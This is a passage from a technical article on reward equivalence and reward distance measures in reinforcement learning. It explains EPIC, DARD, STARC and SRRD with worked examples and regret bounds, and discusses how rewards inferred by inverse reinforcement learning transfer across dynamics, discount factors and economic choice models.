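which is the same as before. V is therefore still the optimal value function, and the same actions are optimal.

For example, to convert the base reward from a discount factor of 0.5 to 0.9, we subtract (0.9 − 0.5) × V(Middle) = 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 from the reward for every arrival in Middle. Via then gives a reward of −2.4 and later 6, so its value is −2.4 + 0.9 × 6 = 3. Direct and slip are still worth 2 and 1.

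If the reward can depend on the action, the earlier reward of 0 for optimal actions and −1 for all others is an even simpler solution. It keeps the same actions optimal at every γ and under all dynamics.

The designer may not want to preserve the optimal policies in this way. At γ = 0.2, direct is optimal under the base reward, but the reward of 0 and −1 built at γ = 0.5 still makes via optimal, because it preserves the old decision without the trade-off between rewards and delay that led to it.

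This also limits what an observer can learn about γ from behaviour. For any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action makes that policy optimal at every discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) describe the set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. This set depends on the discount factor the observer assumes. They propose learning the reward and the discount factor together, using held-out observations to choose between candidates.

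In Xu and colleagues' experiments on four tasks, assuming a discount factor below the true one often gave better results when there was little data. They argue that this happens because fewer policies can be optimal at a lower discount factor, which reduces overfitting. Their explanation seems to need a narrower set of rewards than the one they define, which includes rewards of 1 and 0 like those just described.

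Unlike the set of optimal policies, a policy ordering may have no counterpart at another discount factor. Suppose an agent can leave a state by exit A for a reward of 2, leave by exit B for a reward of 1, or wait there for nothing. Both exits lead to End, and γ is 0.5. The following policies tie:

- Always taking B is worth 1, the same as waiting with probability 2/3 and otherwise taking A.
- Choosing A or B with equal probability is worth 1.5, the same as waiting with probability 0.4 and otherwise taking A.

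No reward at γ = 0.9 gives the same ordering. A would still have to be the only optimal action, so the gaps for B and for waiting, b and w, would both be positive. A policy that waits with probability p and otherwise takes A makes 1/(1 − 0.9p) discounted visits to the state, so it falls short of the optimum by p·w/(1 − 0.9p). The first tie requires b = (2/3)w/0.4, or about 1.67w, and the second requires b/2 = 0.4w/0.64, or b = 1.25w. No positive b and w satisfy both equations.

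## How is the distance between two rewards measured under each notion?

Two learned rewards almost never match exactly, so in practice measuring how far apart they are is more useful than checking whether they are equivalent. The obvious measure, L2 distance, is misleading. It treats each reward as a vector with one entry per transition and takes the straight-line distance between the vectors. The base reward and 100 times the base reward are about 1,052 apart, although they are equivalent under all three notions. Dividing the base reward by 1,000 gives a reward that is only 0.02 from its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

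A better measure gives equivalent rewards a distance of zero, even when their entries differ. The three main measures of this kind are EPIC, DARD and STARC. Each removes changes to the reward that shouldn't count, normalises the scale, and then compares what is left. They differ mostly in which changes they remove.

### How EPIC, DARD and STARC work

Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes potential shaping without using the transition dynamics. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over all actions and all next states, including impossible ones. EPIC replaces each reward by

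R(s,a,s′) + γ·m(s′) − m(s) − γ·m̄,

where m̄ is the average of m over all states. Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts Φ(s) from the reward and also from m(s), so the two changes cancel, and the same happens for s′. The last term cancels constants.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over transitions sampled from a coverage distribution. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change ρ. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

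EPIC's averages can include arbitrary values when the rewards are learned from data. A household robot never teleports across a room during training, so a learned reward for teleporting is arbitrary, but EPIC includes it in m(s). *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) introduced DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. DARD uses a model of the transition dynamics to choose the next states in the averages, so it mostly evaluates rewards on transitions that can happen, though one term still pairs states that may not follow each other. The rest of the calculation is the same as in EPIC.

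DARD uses the dynamics only to remove potential shaping, not successor redistribution. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, remove both. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures, each with three parts:

- a linear function that turns two rewards into the same standard form exactly when they differ by potential shaping and successor redistribution;
- a norm, which measures the size of the standard form so that dividing by it removes the scale;
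- a distance between the results, which must stay within constant factors of some norm.

The simplest standard form uses the value V(s) of any fixed policy. It replaces the reward for taking action a in state s with the expectation of R(s,a,S′) + γV(S′) − V(s). If the policy chooses all actions equally often, the base reward gives V = 2 in Start, 6 in Middle and 0 in End. The standard form is then 0 for direct, 1 for via, −1 for slip and 0 for everything in Middle and End. Each number is how much better or worse that action is than the average action in the same state.

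### The example under each measure

The reward that gives 9 when slip lands in End and −10 when it lands in Middle has the same expected reward for slip as the base reward. The two rewards therefore have the same standard form, so the STARC distance between them is 0.

EPIC does distinguish the two rewards. It adjusts both of slip's outcomes to −0.46 under the base reward, but to 8.54 and −9.46 under the other reward. The averages m(s) are the same for both rewards, so the adjustment doesn't remove the difference. The same happens in DARD.

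The next table gives distances for several pairs of rewards. For EPIC and DARD, the coverage distribution draws states and actions uniformly and draws the next state from the environment's dynamics. EPIC's averages also weight all states and actions equally. For STARC, we use the standard form above, normalise with the L2 norm and take half the L2 distance, so that all three measures run from 0 to 1. The last column gives the most value an agent can lose under the first reward by switching to a policy that is at least as good under the second. This loss is given as a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst policies under the first reward.

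| Pair of rewards | EPIC | DARD | STARC | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base; base doubled and shaped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| base; 9 and −10 for slip | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 |
| base; direct lowered to 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 60% |
| base; its negative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| base and its negative, each with 1,000 added for slip into End and subtracted for slip into Middle | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1 | 100% |

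Under EPIC, the reward with 9 and −10 is four times as far from the base reward as the reward with direct at 0.5, although only the latter changes the policy ordering. Under DARD, the reward with 9 and −10 is closer to the opposite of the base reward than to the base reward.

In the last row, the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders, but both contain the same huge term. This term doesn't affect any policy's value, but it dominates the correlation, so the EPIC and DARD distances between the rewards are close to zero.

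### Regret bounds

Regret is the value an agent loses under one reward by acting on another. The table's last column shows the worst-case regret. A distance is useful for predicting behaviour if a small distance guarantees a small regret.

For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the regret between optimal policies. If an agent follows a policy that is optimal for R₂ instead of one that is optimal for R₁, it loses at most

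16K·‖R₁‖₂·D/(1 − γ)

measured by R₁. Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R₁‖₂ is the size of the reward as a vector. K limits how poorly the coverage distribution represents the transitions that the two optimal policies make: at every time step, each transition must be at most K times as likely under these policies as in the coverage distribution. The bound holds under any dynamics for which this condition is met, including environments nobody has tested.

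The bound can be very loose. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to all 27 transitions in the example, K is 27, and the factor multiplying D is over 1,700 for the base reward. No policy can lose more than 2, so the bound is informative only if D is around 0.001 or smaller.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues extend this bound to any switch between policies, but they object to comparing the loss with the size of the reward vector. A loss of 2 is small compared with entries of 1,000, but in the last row of the table it is the most an agent could lose. They compare the loss with the range of policy values instead, and define two properties of a distance d in a given environment.

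A distance is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂).

So a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret. A distance is *complete* if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, at least one such pair of policies satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L·(max J₁ − min J₁)·d(R₁,R₂).

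A large distance then guarantees that some switch is harmful. Completeness also requires any two trivial rewards to have distance 0.

Every STARC measure is sound and complete, and gives a distance of zero exactly when the two rewards order policies the same way in the given environment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note that any STARC measure agrees, up to constant factors, with the angle between the parallel parts of the two rewards, which determine the policy ordering in the proof of the same-ordering theorem.

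They also prove that any two measures that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, and they call STARC essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. This seems a little strong, because the constants depend on the environment and could be large, and two STARC measures can still disagree about which of two candidate rewards is closer to the true one.

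EPIC has neither property. The same paper proves that it is not sound in any environment, and that it can assign a positive distance to two rewards that order policies the same way under all dynamics. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret. They argue that no distance can do so in arbitrary environments, because all policies may have the same value if the next state is random whatever the agent does. (This requires a reward that doesn't depend on the action.) STARC avoids the problem by fixing the environment, so that rewards that give every policy the same value there count as trivial and have distance 0 from each other.

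Skalse, Motwani and colleagues show that completeness fails for DARD under some dynamics. In their example, an agent moves around a cycle of three states whatever it does, and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive. The proof needs a coverage distribution that includes impossible transitions. Wulfe and colleagues would normally leave these out by sampling from the environment. The reward with 9 and −10 also shows that completeness fails, using only possible transitions.

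The paper leaves open whether a small DARD distance limits regret. The table's last row shows that, at least in the example environment, it cannot limit regret relative to the range of policy values. If we replace 1,000 with increasingly large numbers, the DARD distance approaches 0 but the worst-case regret stays at 100%.

### Experiments with the three measures

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards. In one task, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 to pairs that differed only by shaping and scale. A method that compares the total rewards of whole episodes gave one of these pairs a distance of 0.56. Another method, which searches for the closest equivalent reward, gave 0.58 and took 31 hours to produce its set of comparisons, while EPIC took less than two.

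They then used four algorithms to learn a reward for steering a point around a wall to a goal. To test whether distance predicts performance, they trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved, and scored them by the true reward. The table gives averages over nine training runs, with EPIC distances computed from random behaviour in the original maze.

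| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| true reward | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| learned from demonstrations, state only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| learned from demonstrations, state and action | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

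The moved wall tests altered dynamics, because policies trained in the original maze run into it. EPIC clearly separated the two good rewards from the two bad ones in both mazes. Four learned rewards are too few to show that it can rank rewards of similar quality, and with the moved wall, the reward at an EPIC distance of 0.07 did better than the one at 0.04.

The EPIC distance also depends on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matches the true one except near a false goal, where it gives a higher value than at the real goal. When they sampled from random behaviour, which rarely reaches the false goal, the distance was only 0.02, but policies trained on this reward scored about −30. Sampling from a mixture of random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40.

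Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated tasks: reaching a target while avoiding bouncing balls, and Reacher, which involves moving a two-jointed robot arm to a target. One of their rewards equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In the bouncing-balls task, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A policy trained on this reward scored 12.2, against 9.6 for one trained on the true reward without shaping, so the noise did not harm performance.

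DARD also did better than EPIC with learned rewards. In Reacher, policies trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82.3, and those trained on one learned from preferences scored 32.8. Under random coverage, EPIC placed the reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward (0.165, against 0.182 for the one learned from labels). DARD ranked the two correctly (0.064 for preferences and 0.050 for labels), but the gap between its distances was small given the large gap in performance. The distances changed little when the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics, except in Reacher with expert coverage.

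These experiments use the same dynamics to measure distance and train policies. Wulfe and colleagues recommend DARD only where the dynamics are unlikely to change much. They also found that it works poorly when all nearby transitions have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise can then outweigh the real differences.

The STARC experiment is much larger. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and drew several random rewards for each. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards, using 223 combinations of standard form, norm and distance, and measured how well each combination correlated with the regret between optimal policies:

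| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, L2 norm and distance | 0.856 |
| STARC, L1 norm and distance | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. With the same norm and distance, the STARC standard form beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 cases. The choice of norm also greatly affected EPIC, whose correlation fell to 0.052 with one alternative combination. Random rewards in random environments favour a measure that uses the dynamics, and the experiment tested rewards only in the environment used to compute the distance.

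STARC is harder to measure in large environments, where the researchers have to estimate it from samples. In Reacher, they compared the true reward with four others, on a scale where opposites are 2 apart. The estimates were 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for one with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the first number should be 0. They suggest this error arises because the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That doesn't explain why the estimate for the negative is below 2. Noise in the standard forms would explain both errors, since it makes any two rewards look less related and pushes the estimates towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. Either way, an estimate like this can rank candidates but cannot confirm that two rewards are equivalent.

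### Newer work

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends these measures for evaluating learned rewards without training a policy, if the true reward is available. Two recent papers show how the measures can fail in practice.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied reward distances when the data include only a few of the possible transitions. In a simulation with eight states, they applied random shaping to a constant reward and computed one EPIC-adjusted reward, which should always be 0. It was 0 when every transition was sampled, but its standard deviation rose to 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and to 7.36 when 77% were.

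Their replacement, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), adds further averages that rely mostly on transitions likely to be in the data. They prove that its worst-case error from leftover shaping has an upper limit one third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, assuming the data rarely lacks transitions that the dynamics allow. On a 20 × 20 grid where the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions. EPIC did hardly better than correlating the unadjusted rewards, while SRRD stayed much closer to the correct distance of 0.

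They also used the distances to guess which agent a reward came from, by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. Across 28 combinations of task and type of reward, SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards for the video game StarCraft II, for example, SRRD was right 76.5% of the time, EPIC 67.4% and DARD 69.5%.

Like EPIC, SRRD treats two rewards as equivalent only if potential shaping and positive scaling can turn one into the other, so it would also separate the base reward from the one with 9 and −10. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of their comparison because it needs value functions, which they say can take about as much computation as learning a policy.

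*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) applied EPIC to rewards that large language models wrote for simulated robots. Four methods repeatedly trained a policy, evaluated it and revised the reward. On ten manipulation tasks, the best rewards had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's own reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. On four movement tasks, the distance was 0.3 to 0.45, compared with 0.74. But within these tasks, a smaller distance did not predict a better score. The pooled rank correlations between distance and score were −0.08 and +0.08, though correlations on single tasks reached 0.4 in either direction.

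This doesn't contradict the maze results, where the rewards were either very close to the true reward or very far from it. Distances of 0.2 to 0.45 are far too large for the EPIC bound to be informative. The samples also came from a competent policy, and Gleave and colleagues had warned that expert behaviour covers too few transitions. Training was also limited, so a reward that is easier to learn from could score better than one closer to the benchmark's, and no distance based on equivalence can detect that advantage.

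### Which notion each measure fits

If the coverage distribution includes every transition, the EPIC distance between two rewards that aren't constant after adjustment is zero exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. This is also the condition for the two rewards to agree on all lotteries over trajectories from each state. The earlier pair of rewards with 1 and 0.5 swapped doesn't meet this condition. With two states, two actions, γ = 0.1 and equal weight on every transition, their EPIC distance is 0.43, even though they order policies the same way under all dynamics. So two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance without ordering policies differently in any environment.

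STARC measures distance under the same-ordering notion for one environment, and the distance can change with the dynamics. If a slip always landed in Middle, the STARC distance between the base reward and the one with 9 and −10 would rise from 0 to 0.46. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues therefore advise computing the distance with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used.

DARD is harder to place among the three notions. It assumes that the dynamics are known and will stay similar, but it still counts differences in how reward is spread across the possible outcomes of a single action, which cannot affect any policy's ranking under those dynamics. This matters less when each action has only one possible outcome, because successor redistribution can then change only the rewards for impossible transitions, which DARD mostly ignores.

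None of the three measures fits same-optimum equivalence. Gleave and colleagues give the example of two rewards on a grid that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds, but different ones if the agent sometimes slips towards a cliff. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27. This is a useful warning if the agent might slip, but it is misleading if every move succeeds, because the optimal policies are then the same.

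No distance that changes continuously with the reward can fit this notion. The optimal policies stay the same as the reward for direct rises from 2 towards 3, so the distance from the base reward would have to stay at zero. Without a jump, it would also be zero at 3, where direct ties with via and the two rewards are no longer equivalent. STARC jumps in this way only at trivial rewards, but a measure of same-optimum equivalence would have to jump wherever a new action becomes optimal.

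## Can a reward inferred in one environment be trusted in another?

Suppose the true reward in the example is the base reward, but an observer infers the one that gives 9 when slip lands in End and −10 when it lands in Middle. This mistake is harmless in the original environment because the two rewards rank every policy the same way. But if the chance that slip reaches End rises from 0.5 to 0.9, slip is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 under the base reward, and via is still best at 3. Under the inferred reward, slip is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−7) = 7.4. An agent trained on the inferred reward would therefore always slip, which is the worst policy under the true reward.

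The STARC distance between the two rewards rises from 0 to 0.96, close to its maximum of 1. More data from the original environment wouldn't have prevented the mistake, because an agent would behave the same way there with either reward.

### How far a reward can go wrong

The observer knows only the average of slip's two rewards. Call them x for landing in End and y for landing in Middle. In the original environment they must satisfy

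0.5x + 0.5y = −0.5,

and in the new one their average is

0.9x + 0.1y = L.

These two equations have a solution for every number L. The 9 and −10 come from L = 7.1, and any other L would fit the observed behaviour equally well.

Skalse and colleagues prove this for any reward, any two sets of transition dynamics and any numbers L(s,a). Successor redistribution under the first dynamics can produce a reward whose average under the second is exactly L(s,a) for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ. The two equations that fix the reward's average under each dynamics always have a solution, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

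Skalse and Abate apply this to inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward from an agent's behaviour. Their theorems cover any kind of behaviour that successor redistribution leaves unchanged, including that of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised agents. If the dynamics change for even one action in one state, a reward inferred from the old behaviour may have the wrong optimal policies in the new environment. For any observed behaviour, some pairs of rewards that fit it have a STARC distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the new environment.

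One changed action is enough because its reward can outweigh everything else. For example, suppose one reward adds 100 to the base reward for slipping into End and subtracts 100 for slipping into Middle, while a second does the opposite. Both fit the original behaviour. With a 0.9 chance of reaching End, slip is worth 80.2 under the first reward and −79.8 under the second. How often a policy slips then almost entirely determines its rank, but in opposite directions, and the distance between the two rewards is 0.9999.

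As explained earlier, a change of discount factor can do equally severe damage if actions affect transitions.

To illustrate the result for dynamics, Skalse and Abate use a square grid that wraps around at its edges, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. In the first environment the floor is slippery. A move to the right takes the agent right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip sideways in the same way. In the second environment every move goes exactly where the agent intends. The following pair of rewards has the properties they describe:

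| Where the agent lands | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| straight right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| straight left | −1 | 1 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, moving right earns an average of 1 under both rewards. For the second reward, this average is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Moving left earns −1, and moving up or down earns 0, so the two rewards give every policy the same value. On the other floor, where diagonal moves never happen, each reward is the negative of the other. An agent trained there on the second reward would go left forever, although going right is optimal under the first.

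An observer can make the same kind of mistake without transferring the reward, if they have the wrong model of the environment in which the agent acted. Suppose an agent whose true reward is the one with 9 and −10 has a 0.9 chance of reaching End when it slips, but the observer believes the chance is 0.5. The agent always slips, so the observer infers a reward under which slip is the best action at 0.5, although it is the worst under the true reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to any error in the assumed dynamics or, if actions affect transitions, in the assumed discount factor.

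### What the impossibility results leave open

These theorems concern the worst reward that fits the data, but a small change in the dynamics changes which action is best only if the reward is extreme. Under the reward with 9 and −10, slip is worth 1.16 if its chance of reaching End rises only to 0.51, and via stays best until that chance passes 0.625. For slip to be best at 0.51, its two rewards would have to be about 102 and −103. An observer who knew that no reward in the example was larger than 10 in size could therefore trust the inferred reward at 0.51.

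Skalse and Abate accept that prior knowledge about the reward can help. If the true reward is probably simple and the learning algorithm prefers simple rewards, we can look for a guarantee that covers only simple rewards. Their general theorems don't settle whether such a guarantee holds, because that depends on the class of rewards.

The results about dynamics also require rewards that depend on the next state, since only these allow successor redistribution. In the example, the reward can vary along 21 dimensions without changing the policy ordering, but along only 3 if it depends only on the state and action.

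The remaining three can still cause problems when the transition probabilities change, because they come from potential shaping averaged over the next state using the original probabilities. In the next table, the first reward is the base reward averaged over slip's two outcomes. The second adds shaping with a potential of 20 in Middle, averaged the same way.

| | Averaged base reward | With averaged shaping |
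|---|---|---|
| Reward for direct | 2 | 2 |
| Reward for via | 0 | 10 |
| Reward for slip | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Reward for leaving Middle | 6 | −14 |
| Value of slip, 0.5 chance of End | 1 | 1 |
| Value of slip, 0.9 chance of End | −0.2 | 3.8 |

Direct is worth 2 and via is worth 3 under both rewards and both dynamics. The two rewards order policies identically in the original environment, but when the chance is 0.9, slip is best under the second reward. Restricting the reward to states and actions therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

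### What a second environment reveals

Observing an entropy-regularised agent in a second environment can remove most of the ambiguity in rewards of this restricted kind. Suppose the true reward is the averaged base reward, and the bonus for acting randomly has weight 1. Then the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two actions equals the difference between their values.

Let D be how much more valuable it is to be in Middle than in End. The agent's behaviour in Middle tells us nothing about D, because all actions there are equally good. In Start the agent takes via 67% of the time, direct 24% and slip 9%, which gives two equations:

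ln(via/direct) = 1 = r(via) − r(direct) + 0.5D

ln(slip/direct) = −1 = r(slip) − r(direct) + 0.25D

There are three unknowns, so many rewards fit. When slip's chance of reaching End is 0.9, the agent takes direct 26% of the time and slip 3%, which adds

ln(slip/direct) = −2.2 = r(slip) − r(direct) + 0.05D.

Subtracting the third equation from the second gives 1.2 = 0.2D, so D = 6. This means via earns 2 less than direct and slip earns 2.5 less, as in the true reward. The shaped reward in the table is ruled out because it would make the agent slip 62% of the time in the second environment.

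One ambiguity remains besides the usual constant. Adding 5 to the reward for every action in Start would still fit both environments, because the agent never returns there. The extra reward would matter in a third environment where the agent could return to Start.

Behaviour in one environment leaves one unknown number per state, so two environments leave 2|S| unknowns. The rewards inferred from the two environments must agree for every pair of state and action, which gives |S||A| linear equations. Adding a constant to every reward never affects the behaviour, so at least one degree of freedom always remains. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when no other degree of freedom remains, which means that the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. In the example, the rank would have to be 5, but it is 4 because of the free level in Start. Cao and colleagues (2021), in the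 identifiability paper described earlier, and Rolland and colleagues (2022) give conditions of this kind.

A second discount factor can also determine D. If the dynamics stay the same and γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the log ratio of via to direct rises from 1 to 3.4. The increase of 2.4 equals 0.4D, so D is again 6.

A deadline has a similar effect, because it changes how many steps remain. With one step remaining, an agent in Start compares only immediate rewards, and the logarithm for via against direct is −2. With two steps remaining it is 1, and the difference of 3 is 0.5D. This inference assumes that the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. If the reward can differ at every step, any choice of values for the states at each step gives a reward that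 fits the behaviour. They therefore look for a reward that changes as rarely as possible, and give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one.

If the true reward depends on the next state, an observer who assumes otherwise can get a precise but wrong answer. Under the original base reward, slip is worth 0.2 in the second environment, so the last logarithm is −1.8 instead of −2.2. The calculation then gives D = 4, and the observer could not detect the error from the two environments' data. Without the assumption, the same data still determine how slip compares with direct at every probability, because slipping into End must be worth 2 less than direct and slipping into Middle the same as direct. Two environments are enough here because slip has only two outcomes. An action with more outcomes would generally need more environments.

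People's judgements of whole trajectories can distinguish such rewards without any change of dynamics. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who tends to favour whichever of two trajectories has the higher return, more reliably when the difference is larger. This judge would prefer slipping into End over taking direct in 12% of comparisons under the base reward, but in 99.9% under the reward with 9 and −10. Unlimited comparisons of all the trajectories an agent could follow from the start would determine the reward except for some potential shaping and the rewards for unreachable transitions. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the judge's errors. A new environment could also make some of the unreachable transitions possible.

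### Choosing which environments to observe

Even when a rank condition is met, the amount of data needed depends on how different the environments are. Suppose we want to estimate D with a standard error of 1. If slip has a 0.9 chance of reaching End in the second environment, this takes about 1,300 observed choices in Start per environment. If the chance is 0.51, it takes about 1.2 million, because D then affects the logarithm by only 0.005D.

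For this reason, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) treat transfer as a matter of degree. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) summarises their result as showing that a reward learned in one environment transfers only to dynamics under which behaviour depends on sufficiently similar parts of the reward.

Villin and colleagues ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to obtain. For instance, a robotics laboratory can easily change an object's friction or mass, but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In the example, the best of the three options considered here is to make slip always land in Middle. About 380 choices per environment are then enough, because slip becomes common and its frequency is easier to measure.

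Their method first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once the estimate of the reward is good enough, it calculates how strongly behaviour in each environment depends on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and requests the next demonstrations in the environment where this dependence is greatest. The same calculation also identifies where the current estimate is least safe to use, because that is the same environment.

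Villin and colleagues prove that after n rounds, the largest loss in any of the available environments is proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. This is because the loss grows with the square of the error in the reward, which shrinks like 1/√n. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are available. For environments outside the available set, the guarantee includes a bias that further demonstrations cannot remove. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

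The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, and that the expert is entropy-regularised to a known degree. An expert who departs from this model adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. The proof also requires a very long first phase, because the information that phase must collect grows with the fourth power of the episode length. The experiments used a much shorter first phase, so the practical results look more encouraging than the theory suggests.

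### Using the observed policy as a reward

An observer who only wants to compare policies in the original environment doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the observer can use the logarithm of the observed policy as the reward. For an entropy-regularised agent, this reward differs from the true one by averaged potential shaping, with the agent's value function as the potential, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies.

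In the example, the logarithms of the three probabilities in Start are −0.41 for via, −1.41 for direct and −2.41 for slip. In Middle and End, each of the three actions has probability 1/3, so its reward is −1.10. The values from Start are −1.51, −2.51 and −3.51, each 4.51 below the true values of 3, 2 and 1.

This also lets us predict the effect of removing an action. Without via, the same agent would take direct 73% of the time and slip 27%, and its average value would fall by 0.84. We can compute both figures from the observed frequencies, without knowing how much of via's value comes from its own reward and how much from reaching Middle. Van der Laan and colleagues give estimators for such quantities, with confidence intervals that are valid even when a flexible machine-learning model estimates the policy.

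The result holds only for the discount factor and dynamics under which the agent acted. If via led to End instead of Middle, direct would be the best action under the true reward, with a value of 2 against 0 for via. The logarithms of the action frequencies would still favour via, because the agent often chose it for the value of Middle, which via no longer reaches.

### Which choices can economists predict?

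Economists face the same question when they infer preferences from a series of decisions, such as which job offers a worker accepts. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent picks the best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock the economist cannot see. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) proves that this model is equivalent to an entropy-regularised agent when the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution, shifted to have a mean of zero. Both produce the same choice probabilities from the same reward, so they cannot be distinguished using records of states and actions.

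A counterfactual choice is what the agent would do if something about its situation changed. The observed behaviour determines this choice only if every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the same prediction. We can test this in the example by comparing the averaged base reward with another reward that gives 1 for via, −1 for slip and 0 for everything else, including direct. Both produce the same behaviour in the original environment.

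| Change | Most frequent choice, averaged base reward | Most frequent choice, rival |
|---|---|---|
| remove via | direct | direct |
| add 1.5 to the reward for direct | direct | direct |
| double all rewards in Start | direct | via |
| make via lead to End | direct | via |
| lower γ to 0.2 | direct | via |

All rewards that fit the observed behaviour give the same prediction when an action is removed or a known amount is added to a reward, because these changes leave the shaping terms intact. An economist can therefore predict the effect of a fixed subsidy on one option. Doubling the rewards in one state, as a proportional subsidy might, also doubles the shaping terms there, so they no longer cancel those in other states. A change in dynamics or discounting also stops the terms from cancelling.

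To predict the other cases, economists usually add a normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that fixing the average reward in each state, under any chosen weighting of the actions, leaves exactly one reward that fits the behaviour. Setting every average to zero gives the rival reward in the table, which makes three wrong predictions because the true averages are 0.5 in Start and 6 in Middle. Fixing the averages at these values, and at 0 in End, would recover the true reward exactly. A normalisation is therefore harmless for the first two changes in the table, but for the other three it is an assumption about the true reward that can be false.

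### Carrying a normalised reward to a new environment

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) start from a reward fixed in this way and study how best to use it when the dynamics, the discount factor or the degree of randomness changes. They have demonstrations from a source environment and records of transitions from a target environment, but they observe no rewards in either.

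The obvious method estimates the reward from the source data and then solves the target problem as if the estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries over into the target solution. An alternative is to solve the equations for both environments as a single minimax problem, in which one set of functions is chosen to satisfy the equations and another to expose where they fail. The fit to the source data can then account for which errors would matter most in the target.

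The two methods give the same answer with unlimited data. Hao and colleagues prove that, with finite data, the joint method removes the part of the target error that is directly proportional to errors in solving the source equations, though errors from estimating the transitions in both environments remain. They also prove bounds on the value lost by the final policy and report that tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agree with the theory.

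The joint method has a stricter requirement for the source data, which must cover the states and actions that a good policy would often reach in the target. This could be a serious restriction, since people often want to transfer a reward because the new environment leads to unfamiliar situations. The main analysis also assumes that the expert's choice probabilities are known, though an extension covers the case where they must be estimated.

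Neither method can correct a wrong normalisation. If we set every average reward to zero in the example and then change via so that it leads to End, both methods approach the rival reward as the data grow. Their policies would favour via, although direct is worth 2 more under the true reward.

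## Which equivalence shows that two rewards express one objective?

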